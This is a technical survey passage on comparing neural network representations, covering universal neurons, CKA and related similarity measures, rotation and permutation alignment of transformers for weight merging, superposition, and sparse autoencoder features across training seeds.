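Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied a rotated baseline to individual units. They studied language models of the same design trained from five random seeds, and compared the hidden units in the feed-forward layers, where each unit has its own nonlinear function. Using 100 million tokens of text, they computed the correlation between every unit $i$ in one model and every unit in each of the other four. They then calculated an excess correlation,

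$$\varrho_i=\frac1{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}(a_i,b^{m}_j)-\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}\big(a_i,(Rb^{m})_j\big)\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $b^m$ holds the activations of model $m$'s units, and $R$ is a random matrix that approximately rotates each layer. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) met this standard, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. These shares are low even though the search covered every layer of the other models and let units share a partner. A permutation couldn't match these units more closely, because it is limited to a smaller set of candidates.

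Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share of units counted as universal depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training. Three quarters of the way through, 5.71% of units were universal with a cutoff of 0.5, compared with 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. The share at 0.5 had already reached 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, and over 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

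The units that recur are unusual in several ways. They tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, with occasional strong responses, as one would expect of a unit that detects one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

- Some respond to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a universal unit that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.
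- Others respond to the previous token, for example if it contains a comma, or to the position of a token in the text.
- Others track grammar, such as negation and plurals, or a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada.

Gurnee and colleagues also classified units by their effects. Some make a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, more likely to come next, and others make such a set less likely. A few change the model's confidence without much affecting which tokens it ranks highest. Others can effectively switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text.

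Nandan and colleagues tested how much universal units matter by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the units were in the first layer. Removing all the other feed-forward units, about 94% of the total, reportedly had very little effect. This result is surprising enough that the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

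### Larger networks share a smaller fraction

Some units recur even in networks with different designs and tasks. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators, and typically found around 50 shared concepts for a given set of models and images. These included object outlines, parts such as noses and ears, and colors. The study kept only pairs in which each unit was among the other's closest matches.

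*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version of this rule, in which each unit must be the other's closest match. In the earlier three-unit example, this rule keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. It drops A2 because its closest match, B1, correlates more strongly with A1. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so A3 and B3 count as a match even though their correlation is only 0.40.

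In transformers from different families, the number of matches grew roughly as a power of the number of units, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7, for both language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to about 5 billion. A network with ten times as many units therefore has only three to five times as many matches, so the matched fraction falls by half or more.

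Chance can't account for this growth. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that its activations no longer lined up with the other's, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also produced few matches, and the number didn't consistently increase with size. Brown and colleagues found high scores for untrained networks, but they averaged correlations over all the units of convolutional networks, while Dravid and colleagues counted mutual matches in transformers. If an untrained unit correlates moderately with many others, the average can be high even though few pairs stand out.

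The matched units also became more selective as the models grew. In vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, GPT-5.4 found a shared feature for a larger share of matched units and a smaller share of other units. In language models, matched units increasingly responded to code and mathematics. One matched unit in a Pythia model picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection.

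Their explanation for the shrinking fraction is that features compete for a limited number of units. Suppose that a network represents more features than it has units, so that most units respond to a mixture of features. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature $r$ be proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly the best unit for feature $r$ isolates it from the others. The model assumes that training maximizes

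$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N,$$

where $N$ is the number of units and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings diminishing returns.

At the optimum, a little extra isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any. The gain for feature $r$ is $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$, and setting this equal across features gives

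$$s_r=\Big(\frac{r_0}{r}\Big)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,$$

with $s_r=0$ for all less important features. Adding up the $s_r$ gives a total that grows as $r_0^{\beta}$, and the budget fixes this total at $\kappa N$, so the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. If a unit has a recognizable counterpart only when $s_r$ exceeds some fixed threshold, the number of matched units grows at the same rate. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

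Under this model, two networks can represent exactly the same features even though only a small and shrinking fraction of their units match. But the model is not evidence that they do, because it assumes that networks trained on similar data share the same ranked list of features.

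## What do CKA and other similarity measures add?

Two networks may represent the same features using different combinations of units, in which case matching one unit at a time understates what they share. CKA and other similarity measures allow for this by ignoring certain differences between the networks' activations. The meaning of a high score depends on which differences the measure ignores.

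| Measure | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Permutation matching by correlation | The order of the units, and each unit's mean and scale |
| Soft matching | The order of the units, and differences in layer width |
| Procrustes | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and overall scale |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Any reversible linear map of either layer |
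| Linear regression | Any reversible linear map of the predicting layer, and anything extra it contains |

If A has one unit for curves and B has two identical copies of it, soft matching splits A's unit equally between the copies, and the distance between the layers is zero. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that the best soft matching between layers of equal width is an ordinary permutation.

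CCA finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Linear regression predicts one layer from the other, and the score is the share of variance explained. This score depends on which layer is predicted. If A has units $x_1$ and $x_2$ while B has $x_1$, $x_2$ and an unrelated $x_3$, all with equal variance, B predicts A perfectly but A explains only two thirds of the variance in B.

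### How linear CKA works

As before, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ have one row per unit and one column per input. After subtracting each unit's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z_A,Z_B)=\frac{\lVert Z_AZ_B^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_AZ_A^\top\rVert_F\;\lVert Z_BZ_B^\top\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Z_AZ_B^\top$ is proportional to the covariance between one unit of A and one unit of B. The numerator adds up the squares of these covariances over all pairs of units, so there is no need to decide which unit belongs with which. The denominator makes the same kind of calculation within each network, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 and removes the effect of overall scale.

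CKA can also be computed by comparing inputs instead of units. Each entry of the matrix $Z_A^\top Z_A$ is the dot product of A's activations on two inputs, and CKA measures how well this matrix agrees with B's. It is high when inputs with similar activations in A also have similar activations in B. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change these dot products, so it doesn't change CKA.

### Two units, rotated

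Suppose network A has two independent units, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, and network B has $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Each of the four covariances between the networks is $\pm1/\sqrt2$, so their squares add up to 2. CKA divides this sum by $\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$, which gives 1. The best permutation matches $x_1$ with the difference and $x_2$ with the sum, for an average correlation of 0.71.

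Both scores are right. As in the gear example, you can recover A's units by adding and subtracting B's, and any two inputs are exactly as far apart in B as in A. But no unit in B matches A's $x_1$ unit, and the closest one accounts for only half of its variance.

The table gives the scores for this pair and three others. The Procrustes score is the overlap between the two sets of activations after they are scaled to the same overall size and one is rotated to best match the other.

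| Units of B | Unit matching | Procrustes | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ and $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $3x_2$ | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1 |
| $x_1$ and an unrelated $y$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third row shows that CKA can be stricter than unit matching. Each unit in B has a perfect counterpart in A, but CKA is only 0.78 because one unit is three times as large as its counterpart. In a ReLU network this difference can be meaningless, since the next layer can divide by three.

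### Two early studies that seemed to disagree

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of units that match even when no single units do. A group in A and a group in B match if weighted sums of either group reproduce every unit in the other, with an error of at most a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of that unit's size. As a group, the two rotated units above exactly match $x_1$ and $x_2$, and this match can't be split into smaller ones.

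To find the largest match between two layers, Wang and colleagues started with all the units in both, deleted any unit that the other network's remaining units couldn't reproduce, and repeated this until nothing changed. They applied this method to VGG and ResNet image classifiers trained from different seeds. For most convolutional layers, the largest match contained only a small share of the units, and in deep networks almost none. It was larger near the input and output, which they attributed to the networks having the same images and labels. Even there, small groups rarely matched. They concluded that either the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was the wrong way to compare them.

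A year later, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that measures which ignore every reversible linear map discard too much. If a layer has at least as many independent units as there are test inputs, weighted sums of its units can produce any values on those inputs, so every such layer gets the same score. They proposed CKA instead and tested it on ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was at the same depth.

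| Measure | Layers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4% |
| CCA restricted to the strongest directions (SVCCA, better version) | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result helped make CKA the usual choice, but the test is easier than it may seem. A layer passes if it resembles its counterpart more than it resembles the neighbouring layers, which it can do without sharing most of its features. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

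The invented layer with 301 singular values shows how both studies could be right. Its two networks share one strong direction with variance 196, and each has 300 other directions with variance 1, which we take to be unrelated across the networks. The average canonical correlation is 1/301, or about 0.003, and regression explains 40% of the variance. No units would match by Wang and colleagues' definition unless they tolerated an error of 78% of a unit's size. But CKA is

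$$\frac{196^2}{196^2+300}\approx 0.99,$$

because it weights directions by the product of their variances in the two networks. The shared direction therefore counts 38,416 times as much as any other. So two layers whose paired units correlate at only 0.4 can have a CKA of 0.99.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, though these share more than one direction. The space two networks shared consisted mainly of the directions with the most variance, and had far fewer dimensions than the layer had units. In the last layer before the output, it had about ten dimensions, one for each class in CIFAR-10. High CKA is thus evidence for much the same thing as successful weight matching, namely that networks share some of their dominant directions.

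### Which differences should a measure ignore?

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, derive an answer from the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. They look for every reversible linear map $G$ that can pass through it, so that some other reversible map $H$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Gz)=H\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

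If such a $G$ changes a layer, multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of $H$ undoes the effect exactly.

For ReLU, take one row of $G$ that mixes two units with weights $a$ and $b$. The condition requires that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(az_1+bz_2)=c_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+c_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

1. Setting $z=(-1,0)$ makes the right side zero, so $a$ can't be negative. In the same way, $b$ can't be negative.
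2. Setting $z=(1,0)$ gives $c_1=a$.
3. Setting $z=(1,-t)$ for a positive $t$ leaves the right side at $a$, while the left side is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-bt)$. If $b$ is positive, the left side reaches zero for large $t$, so $a$ must be zero.

Each row can therefore contain only one nonzero weight, which must be positive, so the allowed maps are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each unit. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, only permutations are allowed. With no nonlinear function, every invertible map is allowed, and CCA suits this case.

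By this standard, CKA wrongly ignores rotations in a ReLU layer and wrongly depends on the scale of individual units. Godfrey and colleagues' alternative scales every unit's activations to the same size and then finds the best permutation. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it gave scores of 0.62 in an early layer and 0.44 in a later one, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 when they allowed any rotation. If the activations are centered, the permutation scores correspond to matched-unit correlations of about 0.71 and 0.38. The later layer's correlation is close to the typical value Jordan and colleagues reported.

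They also tested how often units respond to a recognizable concept. Rotating the layer made this less common in an ordinary ResNet50, but not when they removed the ReLU from the outputs they were testing. This supports the idea that the nonlinear function gives individual units their special status.

But Wang and colleagues also have a good reason to ignore linear maps. The next layer takes weighted sums of the activations, so the same information is available to it from any two layers that span the same space. Godfrey and colleagues' criterion concerns the previous step, where a ReLU layer produces its activations and generally can't produce a rotated version of them. So whether rotations matter depends on whether we are asking about the information in a layer or about its units. The scale of each unit is also less arbitrary in practice than the derivation suggests because, as Godfrey and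 colleagues acknowledge, weight decay favours some scales over others.

### A few images can decide the score

CKA's emphasis on large directions makes it sensitive to outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of activations with a copy in which they had moved some of the points a long way in one direction. They derived the value that CKA approaches as the distance grows. When only one of $n$ points moves, it is

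$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $\hat x$ is the point's original position and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy. For 10,000 images, 100 dimensions and a point of typical size, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.001, even though 9,999 images have exactly the same activations as before.

They then took a network's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved those for one class further from the others, without crossing a linear classifier's boundaries between classes. CKA with the original activations fell towards zero, although the same classifier had over 90% accuracy on both sets. In another experiment, they retrained a network so that a heatmap of the CKA scores between its own layers formed pictures such as a carrot and a sword. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and at least 85.3%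 afterwards.

Ordinary training can also produce such outliers. In very deep or wide networks, long runs of layers often have nearly identical activations by CKA, but the same layers differ greatly between seeds. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) traced these runs to the single direction of greatest variance and found that removing that direction nearly eliminated them. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) showed that a small group of images creates the direction. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the runs in all three networks tested, and for one of them 1% was enough. A low CKA between two such networks may therefore reflect background colors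 more than the rest of what they learned.

High scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, even though their filters looked very different. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the result probably depends on the setup.

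CKA scores also depend on the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the usual estimate is inflated when units far outnumber inputs, even for random data. With enough random units, the activations for any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so both tables of dot products have large values only on the diagonal and look alike. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds the opposite error in another popular estimator, which can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when it uses only a sample of the inputs and units.

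### The same function with different activations

Braun, Grant and Saxe studied how far a network's function determines its activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), they work out every solution for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, which compute $W_2W_1x$. For any reversible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x,$$

so the hidden activations can change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$ without affecting the output. Using this freedom, they found a solution whose hidden activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant. The reverse is also possible, since changing only $W_2$ gives a different function with the same hidden activations.

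Network A, with units $x_1$ and $x_2$, and network B, with units $x_1$ and $3x_2$, can both output $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged. A uses weights of 1 throughout, while B multiplies $x_2$ by 3 and then divides by 3. They compute exactly the same function, but their CKA is 0.78.

Braun and colleagues then looked for pressures that would tie activations to the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does this, but accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't, because those two depend only on the overall function. Errors in $W_2$ are multiplied by the hidden activations, and errors in $W_1$ are multiplied by $W_2$, so the damage grows with the size of both. If all the weights in the example receive equal noise, the damage is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for A and 11.1 for B, so the same noise does almost three times as much damage to B.

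The solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same hidden activations up to a rotation, so any two have a CKA of 1, but their units can differ. The rotated network from the first example is as robust as A, since its squared weights also sum to 4. Pressure toward robustness can therefore explain high CKA in a linear network, but not matching units.

ReLU networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its activations for 1,024 images so that the activations together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding units that don't affect the output, and several of these made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. These experiments show that such solutions exist, but not whether training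 usually finds them. Training from small random weights produced activations that reflected the task, and weight decay also favours small weights, so real networks may vary less than the theory permits.

Two papers from 2026 show that networks can match in some respects without a high CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows this for networks that are exactly aligned by the paper's definitions, because rescaled, duplicated or redundant features affect the score. Once these are removed, alignment guarantees a perfect score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fall below a CKA threshold, if one model stretches the distances unevenly.

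### Does CKA predict connectivity after permutation?

Permuting a network's units doesn't change CKA, but it can lower the loss barrier from a high value to zero. So CKA can't show whether a particular permutation is good. At most, it could predict whether a good permutation exists.

High CKA doesn't guarantee that a permutation of hidden units connects two networks. For example, two linear networks, A and B, can both output $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged while A's hidden units are $x_1$ and $x_2$ and B's are $-x_1$ and $-x_2$, with B's output weights reversing the signs again. Their CKA is 1, but averaging their weights directly gives all zeros. Swapping B's units first, the only other permutation, gives a merged network that incorrectly outputs $(x_1-x_2)/2$ and $(x_2-x_1)/2$. ReLU networks can't flip signs as freely, but the hand-built pair in *Git Re-Basin*, which no permutation connects,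 also has a CKA of 1 in its second hidden layer.

Networks that merge easily can also have low CKA. In the earlier four-unit example, A computes $x_1$, B computes $x_2$, and the merged network makes no errors. If the two classes are equally common and the sizes of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and exponentially distributed, the CKA between the hidden layers is only 0.2. That similarity exists only because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same sign.

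In practice, high CKA and a low barrier after permutation could still occur together. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, and the barrier also falls with width. Matched-unit correlation stays nearly flat, so CKA tracks the barrier more closely than matched-unit correlation does. But these trends come from different experiments, and width might raise CKA and lower the barrier for separate reasons.

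Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, come closest to a direct test. They copied a ResNet20 during training, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both networks on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to create a barrier between the finished networks. They measured this barrier with and without weight matching. They also measured the angle whose cosine is CKA; the angle is zero when the geometry is identical. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar activations near the output. Since weight matching didn't lower the barriers, the same relationship should hold after permutation.

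This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The networks in each pair started from the same weights, apart from the small change, so they weren't independently trained. Larger and earlier changes increased both the barrier and the difference in activations, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Weight matching may also have missed a better permutation. Kwok and colleagues themselves warn that similar representations don't guarantee that two networks can be averaged.

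No one appears to have directly tested whether CKA predicts the barrier between independently trained networks. This would require training many pairs with the same width and training settings but separate random starts, then measuring CKA in every layer and the barrier after applying the best permutation found. If pairs with higher CKA consistently had lower barriers, CKA would have some predictive value beyond the effect of width. For now, neither measurement can replace the other.

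## What does unit matching miss when features are rotated or superposed?

Unit matching misses features that lie along directions spread across several units. It also misses features when both networks have more features than units and combine them differently. Transformers are the main concern, because there is little reason to expect features to align with units in large parts of them.

### Which parts of a network have preferred axes

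Brown and colleagues' rotation experiment showed that hidden units form a privileged basis. They do so because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. ReLU leaves the activations (3, 4) unchanged, but if we first rotate them by a quarter turn to (−4, 3), it returns (0, 3), and no later layer can recover the −4.

Only some parts of a transformer work like this. The hidden units of the feed-forward layers do, but the entries of the residual stream, the running sum for each token, don't. Every attention layer and feed-forward layer reads the stream through a weight matrix, computes something, and adds the result back. A normalization step rescales the stream before each layer reads it, and the simplest version, RMSNorm, divides all $d$ entries by the same number:

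$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

A rotation $O$ doesn't change the length of $x$, so normalizing and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalizing. Now rotate everything that the layers write to the stream, and replace each reading matrix $W$ by $WO^\top$. Each layer then receives

$$WO^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Ox)=WO^\top O\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=W\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x),$$

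exactly as before. Every rotation of the stream therefore gives an equivalent network, and separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same one.

In real models, the residual stream is slightly less free to rotate. Many use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, and most multiply each entry by a learned constant. These steps depend on particular axes, but folding them into the neighbouring weight matrices removes that dependence without changing what the network computes. The network's function therefore gives the residual stream no privileged basis, but training may still favour some axes, because Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, scales its updates separately for each weight.

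*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* sorts the parts of a transformer by the changes they allow.

| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave the function intact |
|---|---|
| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer | Reordering; with ReLU, also splitting a unit into scaled copies |
| Attention heads within a layer | Reordering, or splitting a head into scaled copies |
| Queries and keys, or values and outputs, within one head | Any reversible linear map, if the partner matrix undoes it |
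| Residual stream | Any rotation or reflection, if all layers use the same one |

The third row follows from how an attention head works. The head's attention weights are computed by multiplying the residual stream by a query matrix and a key matrix, and only the product of these two matrices affects the result. Likewise, only the product of the value and output matrices affects what the head passes on.

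Many current models use rotary position encoding, which removes part of this freedom. It rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which puts another matrix between them. A change to the keys can now cancel a change to the queries only if the change to the queries commutes with that matrix. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, the only changes that do so rotate and scale each pair of dimensions separately. In a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. The values and outputs keep their full freedom.

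### How to align two residual streams

Permuting the entries of the stream uses only a tiny part of the freedom available. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* instead looks for a rotation that makes the two networks' weights as similar as possible. The procedure needs no data:

1. Collect the weights that connect to the residual stream in matrices $R_A$ and $R_B$, and find the rotation or reflection $O$ that minimizes $\lVert R_A-R_BO\rVert^2$.
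2. Apply $O$ to network B, then pair its attention heads with A's by comparing the products of their weight matrices.
3. Pair the hidden units of each feed-forward layer by ordinary weight matching, using the rotated weights.
4. Repeat until the result settles, which took about five rounds for small vision transformers.

Finding the rotation is easier than finding a permutation in one respect, because it has an exact solution. Expanding the square shows that $O$ should maximize the trace of $O^\top R_B^\top R_A$. If $R_B^\top R_A$ has singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, this trace is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of $V^\top O^\top U$. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when $O=UV^\top$, which makes every diagonal entry 1.

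Another method, learned matching, starts from this alignment and uses the loss to improve it. Each step averages A with the aligned B, giving A a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and measures the merged network's loss on training data. It then adjusts the rotation and permutations to lower that loss, and replaces the results with the nearest valid rotation and permutation matrices.

The paper tested these methods on small six-layer transformers trained from different random seeds. The residual stream had 256 dimensions in the image classifiers and 512 in the language models, which were based on GPT-2. The table gives the loss barriers.

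| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison. Both methods optimize the merged network's loss, but one can only permute the entries of the stream, while the other can rotate it. Only rotation brought the barrier to zero for the image classifiers. For the language models, rotation removed about three quarters of the barrier that remained after permutation.

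A low barrier doesn't by itself show that networks share features, because a search through the loss can find one without lining up anything similar, as the straight-through permutations showed. But here most of the improvement for the image classifiers came from weight matching, which doesn't use the loss. Learned matching hardly changed the pairing of heads and hidden units, and its corrections to the rotation mostly turned directions by less than 45 degrees. The paper describes these corrections as minor, although a direction turned by 45 degrees has a cosine of only 0.71 with the original. When the search started from weight matching, the barrier vanished within two passes through the data, but without that start a barrier remained after 15 passes. The weights of these networks evidently have a good deal in common once the stream is rotated, and a test restricted to permutations would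 have missed it.

### Larger models

The evidence is weaker for larger language models. Li and Shen extended learned matching by letting both networks rotate towards each other and by adding the reversible maps inside attention heads. The barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18 for two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, from 7.50 to 0.55 for two 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on different collections of web text, and from 8.10 to 1.53 for two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models.

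Weight matching alone barely lowered the barrier here, as with the 160-million-parameter pair discussed earlier, even though Li and Shen describe it as including a rotation of the residual stream. Barriers were low only when the search could use the loss.

The results also suggest that the search did more than line up existing features. It used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Li and Shen measured the barrier on the test portion of the same collection. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The two original one-billion-parameter models scored about 17.7 and 17.6, and the network halfway between them scored 22.3. But a mixture of 90% one model and 10% the other scored about 13, better than either original. The alignment can't change what the originals compute, so the search must have selected one that makes mixtures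 good at predicting Wikipedia text. The merged network did worse on other tasks. It answered 64.4% of the questions in SciQ, a science quiz, compared with 83.9% for an original model, and 37.2% of those in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 56.7%.

Li and Shen take their findings as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on a common representation of the world. The barriers alone are not enough evidence for that hypothesis.

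A rotation of a stream with 2,048 entries has about two million adjustable numbers, so the search may have found a way to keep the networks from interfering with each other instead of matching the features they share. Measuring the cross terms would help distinguish these cases.

Tran and colleagues had less success aligning heads and hidden units using the weights alone. They found linear connectivity when they retrained only a network's attention layers, but when they retrained the whole network, they found it only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or three large text collections. Their method, as described, doesn't rotate the residual stream, which may partly explain the weaker results. As with permutations, failing to find a good alignment doesn't prove that none exists.

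Rotating only the insides of attention heads isn't enough to align two networks either. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the best such rotation exactly for two separately pretrained vision transformers. It raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a simple average of their weights only from 7.6% to 10.2%, which is about chance. Bürgin and colleagues observe that vision transformers generally seem easier to align than language models.

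### More features than units

Rotations can't align two networks if they combine their features in different ways. Suppose a layer has two units but must represent three features: whether a text is in French, is computer code, or is a recipe. Unit 1 can be positive for French and negative for code, while unit 2 is positive for recipes. The next layer recovers French as $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1)$ and code as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u_1)$. This fails only when French and code occur together, because they cancel. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one of every 10,000, so the network can represent the extra feature with very few errors.

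Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has units. It depends on the features being sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. In larger layers, the features usually lie along nearly perpendicular directions rather than exactly opposite ones, so each interferes slightly with many others.

Now add legal text as a fourth feature, and let two networks pair the features differently.

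| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | French − code | Recipes − legal |
| Network B | French − recipes | Code − legal |

Both networks represent the same four features, and the next layer can recover each of them from either network. But if the features are independent and equally common, the best pairing of units has a correlation of only 0.5, the best linear map from B to A explains only half of A's variance, and CKA is also 0.5. In the earlier example of two rotated units, CKA and linear maps revealed shared features that unit matching had missed, but here they miss them too because recovering the features takes a nonlinear step.

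A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and superposition is only one possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could have no more features than units and still place them along perpendicular directions that don't follow the unit axes. A rotation can align such features across two networks, but it generally can't align features that the networks have superposed differently.

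### Comparing directions found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features whether or not they align with individual units. An autoencoder turns a vector of activations $h$ into a longer list of feature activations, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_eh+b)$, and reconstructs $h$ as $\hat h=W_dz$, usually plus a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes many features being active at once. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. In the French and code example, a successful autoencoder for each network would find four features and give each its own entry in $z$, so the two networks' lists would match one to one.

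Lan and colleagues pair the two networks' features by how their activations correlate on the same text, which doesn't require the networks to share axes. Comparing feature directions does, because if one network's residual stream is a rotated version of the other's, the same feature will point in a different direction in each.

McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested this on nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, trained from different seeds, and on a much smaller set of transformers that check whether brackets match. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model failed on the others. Its explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation, was negative in every internal layer from the second block onward. McCann then used the Procrustes method to fit a rotation from each model's activations to those of the model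 the autoencoder was trained on. After this rotation, the same autoencoder reached an explained variance between 0.85 and 0.99 without retraining.

The rotations looked random. The squared distance between a $d$-dimensional rotation $R$ and the identity is $2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. For a stream with 512 entries, the expected distance is therefore about $\sqrt{1024}=32$, and the average measured distance was 31.99. The nearest permutation was only about 7% closer to $R$ than the identity was, no better than for a random matrix. Matching the entries of two residual streams one by one would thus be close to useless, which fits the poor results for permutations in transformer merging.

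McCann concludes that the features are universal up to a rotation. But in the same experiments, each feature direction in one Pythia model had a close match in another even before any rotation, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the two models' residual streams differed by a random rotation, the closest match among 16,000 directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.2. McCann doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training.

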